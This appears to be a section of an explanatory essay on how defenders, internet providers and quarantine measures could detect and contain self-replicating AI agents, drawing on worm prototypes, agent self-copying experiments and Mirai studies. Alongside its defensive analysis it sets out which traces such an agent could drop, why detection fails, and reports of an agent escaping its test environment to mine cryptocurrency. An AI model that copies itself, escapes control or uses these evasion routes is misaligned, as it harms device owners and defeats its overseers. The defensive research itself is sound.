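Guan and colleagues warn that these traces result from how they built the prototype and are not inherent to AI-driven worms. They did not encrypt its communications, vary its code, delete its traces or disguise its processor use. They expect an attacker could use a model's reasoning for concealment, just as they used it for breaking in.

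Some traces would be harder for an attacker to give up than others. The worm could break into certain machines only with passwords it had found on other machines, so it would have fewer targets if it stopped reusing passwords. Relayed copies need regular contact with a model, whatever port they use. The small model also needed ready-made tools to package and launch a copy, and those tools presumably looked much the same on every machine. Defenders who had examined one copy could therefore recognise such components in others, even if the worm wrote new attack code for each target.

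An agent's mistakes can also help reveal it. The worm's attacks on web applications often failed because the model made up page addresses, and a web server normally logs each request for a missing page as an error. A burst of these errors caused by a machine inside the company deserves attention. This sign should become less useful as models improve and guess wrong less often.

In their report on Palisade's experiments, Air and colleagues list four observable signs that an agent is copying itself: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference processes and network scanning. They also give four reasons why detection is difficult in practice.

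- **Transfers varied.** The agents moved the weights with several standard file-copying tools or downloaded them from Hugging Face. This defeats a rule that looks for one tool. A rule based on volume would still work, since about 119 GB arrived on the target either way.
- **Set-ups varied.** Each copy had different folder paths, startup scripts and configuration formats. But Air and colleagues counted a copy as running only after it had launched vLLM, a common inference program, so a search for that program would have found all of them. An agent outside the laboratory could use other software.
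- **Legitimate work looks the same.** Teams that build AI systems routinely move large models and start inference servers. I think this is the most serious of the four problems, because the machines best suited to hosting an agent are often the ones where its activity looks normal.
- **Copying is fast.** As described earlier, copies can appear faster than people find and remove them by hand. Software that isolates a suspicious machine automatically could act in time, but a company will allow this only if false alarms are rare.

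Guan and colleagues also recommend measures that slow an agent down even if no one has detected it, which makes them more important against agents that hide well. A "zero-trust" network requires proof of identity with every request, so a stolen password gives access to fewer systems. Companies can also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses before a worm exploits them.

### Decoys and unused addresses

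A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a vulnerable machine and records whoever attacks it. A darknet here means a block of unused internet addresses, so any traffic that arrives there is suspicious. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) used both to track Mirai, a family of malware that has been spreading among cameras, routers and other connected devices since 2016.

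Mirai was unusually easy to recognise because its search messages contain a 32-bit number, normally random, that always equals the destination address. An unrelated message matches by chance about once in 4.3 billion, so there were practically no false alarms. Many infections were still missed. The researchers' darknet of about 300,000 addresses detected around 150 infected addresses a day at one European internet provider. Their honeypot and the outside feed of infection reports that the provider relied on each detected only about a tenth as many.

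Over ten and a half months, the feed listed 658 infected addresses at this provider and the honeypot caught 512, of which 281 were also in the feed. If the two detected addresses independently, the honeypot found about 43% of all infected addresses (281 of 658) and the feed found about 55% (281 of 512). The true shares are probably lower, because the feed also draws on honeypots, so it tends to catch the same devices.

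An agent could be much harder to catch with a darknet than Mirai, which constantly scans the whole internet. An agent that tried one random address a minute would reach a darknet of 300,000 addresses about once every ten days, and one that searched only the home network it was already on would never reach it.

Decoys inside a company's network are more promising. The Toronto worm attempted about 64 break-ins in an average week. Suppose a company adds two decoys to a network of 33 machines, and the worm picks its targets at random. The chance that it misses both decoys in 64 attempts is

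$$\left(\frac{33}{35}\right)^{64} \approx 0.02.$$

An agent would hit a decoy within its first 12 attempts about half the time. False alarms should be rare, since employees have no reason to log in to a decoy. A more careful agent might avoid machines that look too easy to break into, but it would also pass up real ones.

The timing of commands sent to a decoy can also hint at what is attacking it. A fixed script usually responds almost at once. A model running at 30 tokens per second needs just over three seconds to write a 100-token command, and the 15 television boxes would need more than four minutes. Pauses that grow with the length of the command suggest a language model, though a person typing produces them too.

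Methods for recognising an agent from ordinary traffic are less developed. The traffic fingerprints described earlier come from hosted agent services, and a self-contained agent produces only part of the same traffic. A provider could therefore learn little from a classifier's error rates on hosted agents about how well the classifier would detect a self-contained agent in a customer's home.

### What an internet provider can see

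When a commercial model is used in an attack, the company that runs it can examine the requests. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which its coding agent, Claude Code, carried out 80 to 90% of the work. No company has that access when an open-weight model runs on a hacked home device. The customer's internet provider may be the only outsider that sees any of the model's activity.

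Çetin and colleagues found that providers are well placed to act against this kind of malware. Of the roughly 90 million infected addresses they sorted by type of network, 88% belonged to home broadband providers. An agent that needs data-centre GPUs would be distributed differently, but one that runs on television boxes should have a distribution similar to Mirai's.

An internet provider can see that 13.5 GB went from one customer's home to another's without decrypting anything. Most household traffic runs between the home and a large service such as a video site, so a multi-gigabyte transfer between two homes stands out. But people also make such transfers themselves, for example when they back up photos to a relative's storage device, share files or send video footage. A provider watching for such transfers would miss an agent that downloaded its weights from a public site or copied itself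 to another device in the same home. If the two homes had different providers, each provider would see only its own end of the transfer.

A model split across computers in several homes should be easier to spot than a single transfer. Each computer sends small messages to the next one for every token, and the pattern repeats for as long as the agent works. Online games and video calls also connect homes directly, but their traffic stops when people go to bed.

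In either case the provider learns which home is involved but not necessarily which device. Çetin and colleagues describe this as one of the main obstacles to cleaning up household devices, along with the lack of a simple repair to recommend.

### False alarms among millions of homes

Suppose a provider serves 5 million homes and 500 of them, one in 10,000, host an agent. A detector notices 95% of the infected homes in a month and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of its alarms that are correct is

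$$\frac{500 \times 0.95}{500 \times 0.95 + 4{,}999{,}500 \times 0.001} = \frac{475}{5{,}475} \approx 8.7\%.$$

The provider would wrongly flag more than ten homes for each infected one it found. If a support call took 20 minutes, contacting all 5,475 customers would take about 1,800 hours, or a month's work for 11 people. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one home in 10,500. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the provider runs the test. If 0.1% of innocent homes triggered the detector every day instead of every month, the provider would get 150,000 false alarms a month.

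A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose 80% of the infected homes on the list also show some other sign, such as contact with a decoy, and only 1% of the innocent ones do. The list shrinks to 380 infected homes and 50 innocent ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms are correct. But a household that experiments with open-weight models as a hobby might trigger both a check for large model files and a check for inference traffic, so those two checks are not independent.

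The detector's alarms also become more reliable as the agent spreads. With 50,000 infected homes, about 91% of the original alarms would be correct without a second check. An agent that doubled every three days would grow from 500 homes to 50,000 in about 20 days. The provider could then act on the alarms, but it would have a hundred times as many homes to clean.

A provider can also use the early alarms to find a copy of the agent to study. If 8.7% of flagged homes have a real agent, the provider has to examine 11 or 12 on average to find the first one, and it would need permission to examine a customer's device. In the copy, it may find something as distinctive as Mirai's number, such as the harness's files or the addresses that the copies contact. It could then search the whole network for that feature, with far fewer errors than the general detector. This would be harder if the agent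 rewrites parts of itself.

### Whether infected homes get cleaned

Once a provider knows which customers are infected, someone in the home still has to act. Çetin and colleagues tested how often people do, working with a European provider that has several million customers. The provider received a daily feed of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on hacked machines.

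The provider's strongest measure was a "walled garden", a quarantine network from which a home could reach only 41 approved websites. Anyone who tried to open another site saw a notice about the infection and instructions for removing it. Customers could leave by filling in a form about what they had done to fix the problem, or by asking staff to restore the connection. The provider released them after 30 days even if they had done neither. Customers quarantined twice within 30 days could no longer use the form.

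Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email, or no notification for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection was gone by the end of the 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21. They also followed the provider's business customers, who were not randomly assigned and received no notifications.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
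|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not notified | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, not notified | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. Quarantine made a difference of 18 percentage points compared with no notification, although the groups were small and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 33.

The 74% is due more to how Mirai works than to what its victims did. Mirai does not survive a restart, so restarting a device removes it even if the owner doesn't know about the infection. About 37% of the infections in the unnotified group appeared in the darknet data only once or twice and were gone within an hour. Business customers may have stayed infected longer because they restart their devices less often.

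Restarting a device would not remove an agent that stores its weights and harness on disk and starts again when the device does. The 92% clean-up rate might not apply to such an agent, since some of the quarantined customers may have done little more than restart a device. In interviews, many described the wrong remedy, such as running antivirus software on a PC when a different device was infected.

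But restarts can't be the whole explanation. A restarted device is still vulnerable, and in the laboratory Mirai reinfected such devices within minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers quarantined in an earlier part of the study showed signs of infection again over the following five months. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

Quarantine also limits an agent before anyone has cleaned the device, because it works much like an internet shutdown for a single home. But an agent still on the device when the customer leaves quarantine could carry on.

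To hold steady an agent that doubles every three days, defenders would have to clean about 21% of infected devices a day. The median cleanup time of 26 hours corresponds to 47% a day, but slower cases brought the average over the full 14 days down to about 17%. Quarantine therefore might or might not keep up, even if the provider knew about every infected home. This provider's feed listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses visible on a given day. If quarantine reached a tenth of the homes and restarts did nothing, at most about 5% of devices would become clean each day, so better detection would have helped this provider more than better instructions.

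Çetin and colleagues also expect quarantine to be hard to scale up because providers have weak incentives to use it. A provider has to pay for support calls and risks annoying its customers, while much of the benefit goes to the people the infected devices would have attacked. When its quarantine network was full, the provider they studied sometimes only sent customers an email, which had no observable effect.

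### What miners, intrusions and botnets suggest

Hidden cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's processor to earn money for someone else, are the most familiar malware that steals computing power. A miner earns in proportion to the work it does, so its operator has a reason to keep the processor busy all the time, and a slow, hot machine may prompt the owner to investigate. An agent can be less noticeable because it can sit idle for most of the day, but it loses that advantage if it mines cryptocurrency to fund itself, which is plausible. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study, by scientists linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

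In 2024, companies took a median of 10 days to notice an intrusion, but this figure can include only intrusions that someone eventually found. Some attackers also reveal themselves, as ransomware gangs do when they demand payment. An agent whose only goal is to keep running has no reason to do this, so the median for such agents could be longer, unless failed break-ins expose them. Private homes usually have no security team to start an investigation.

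The history of Mirai suggests that malware on household devices can last for years after researchers have learned to recognise it. After its source code became public, others built new variants from it. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, a later study from Delft University of Technology, uses more than four years of darknet data and describes Mirai as still among the dominant malware families. The family's persistence is little indication of how long any one device stayed infected. A population of agents could last in the same way if people kept launching new versions from published weights and a leaked harness.

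Defenders have disrupted other botnets by blocking the messages that control them. One contributor to the NANOG mailing list's *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet* thread reports that filtering services have done this effectively to Aisuru and Kimwolf. The same method could stop a relayed agent but not a self-contained one, which takes no orders from outside. If a self-contained agent can also adapt to unfamiliar devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect, it would be harder to confine to one brand of television box.

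Botnets like Kimwolf also generate much more traffic than an agent needs to. The same contributor suggests that customers who complain about a slow connection switch off their Android devices to see whether it improves. That test works because an attack can use all of the connection's capacity. A full 1,000 Mbit/s connection carries 10.8 TB a day, about 150,000 times as much as a relayed agent exchanges with its model. If a customer switched off a device that hosted such an agent, they wouldn't notice a difference in speed.

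People don't always act on an infection, even an obvious one. In January 2026, the operator Tim Burke wrote on the NANOG mailing list that many owners of television boxes used for piracy just want their sports and news channels. When told the box is full of malware, he said, they deny it and keep using the box, even while botnet traffic saturates their connection. An agent that didn't affect the picture or the connection would give them even less reason to unplug the box.
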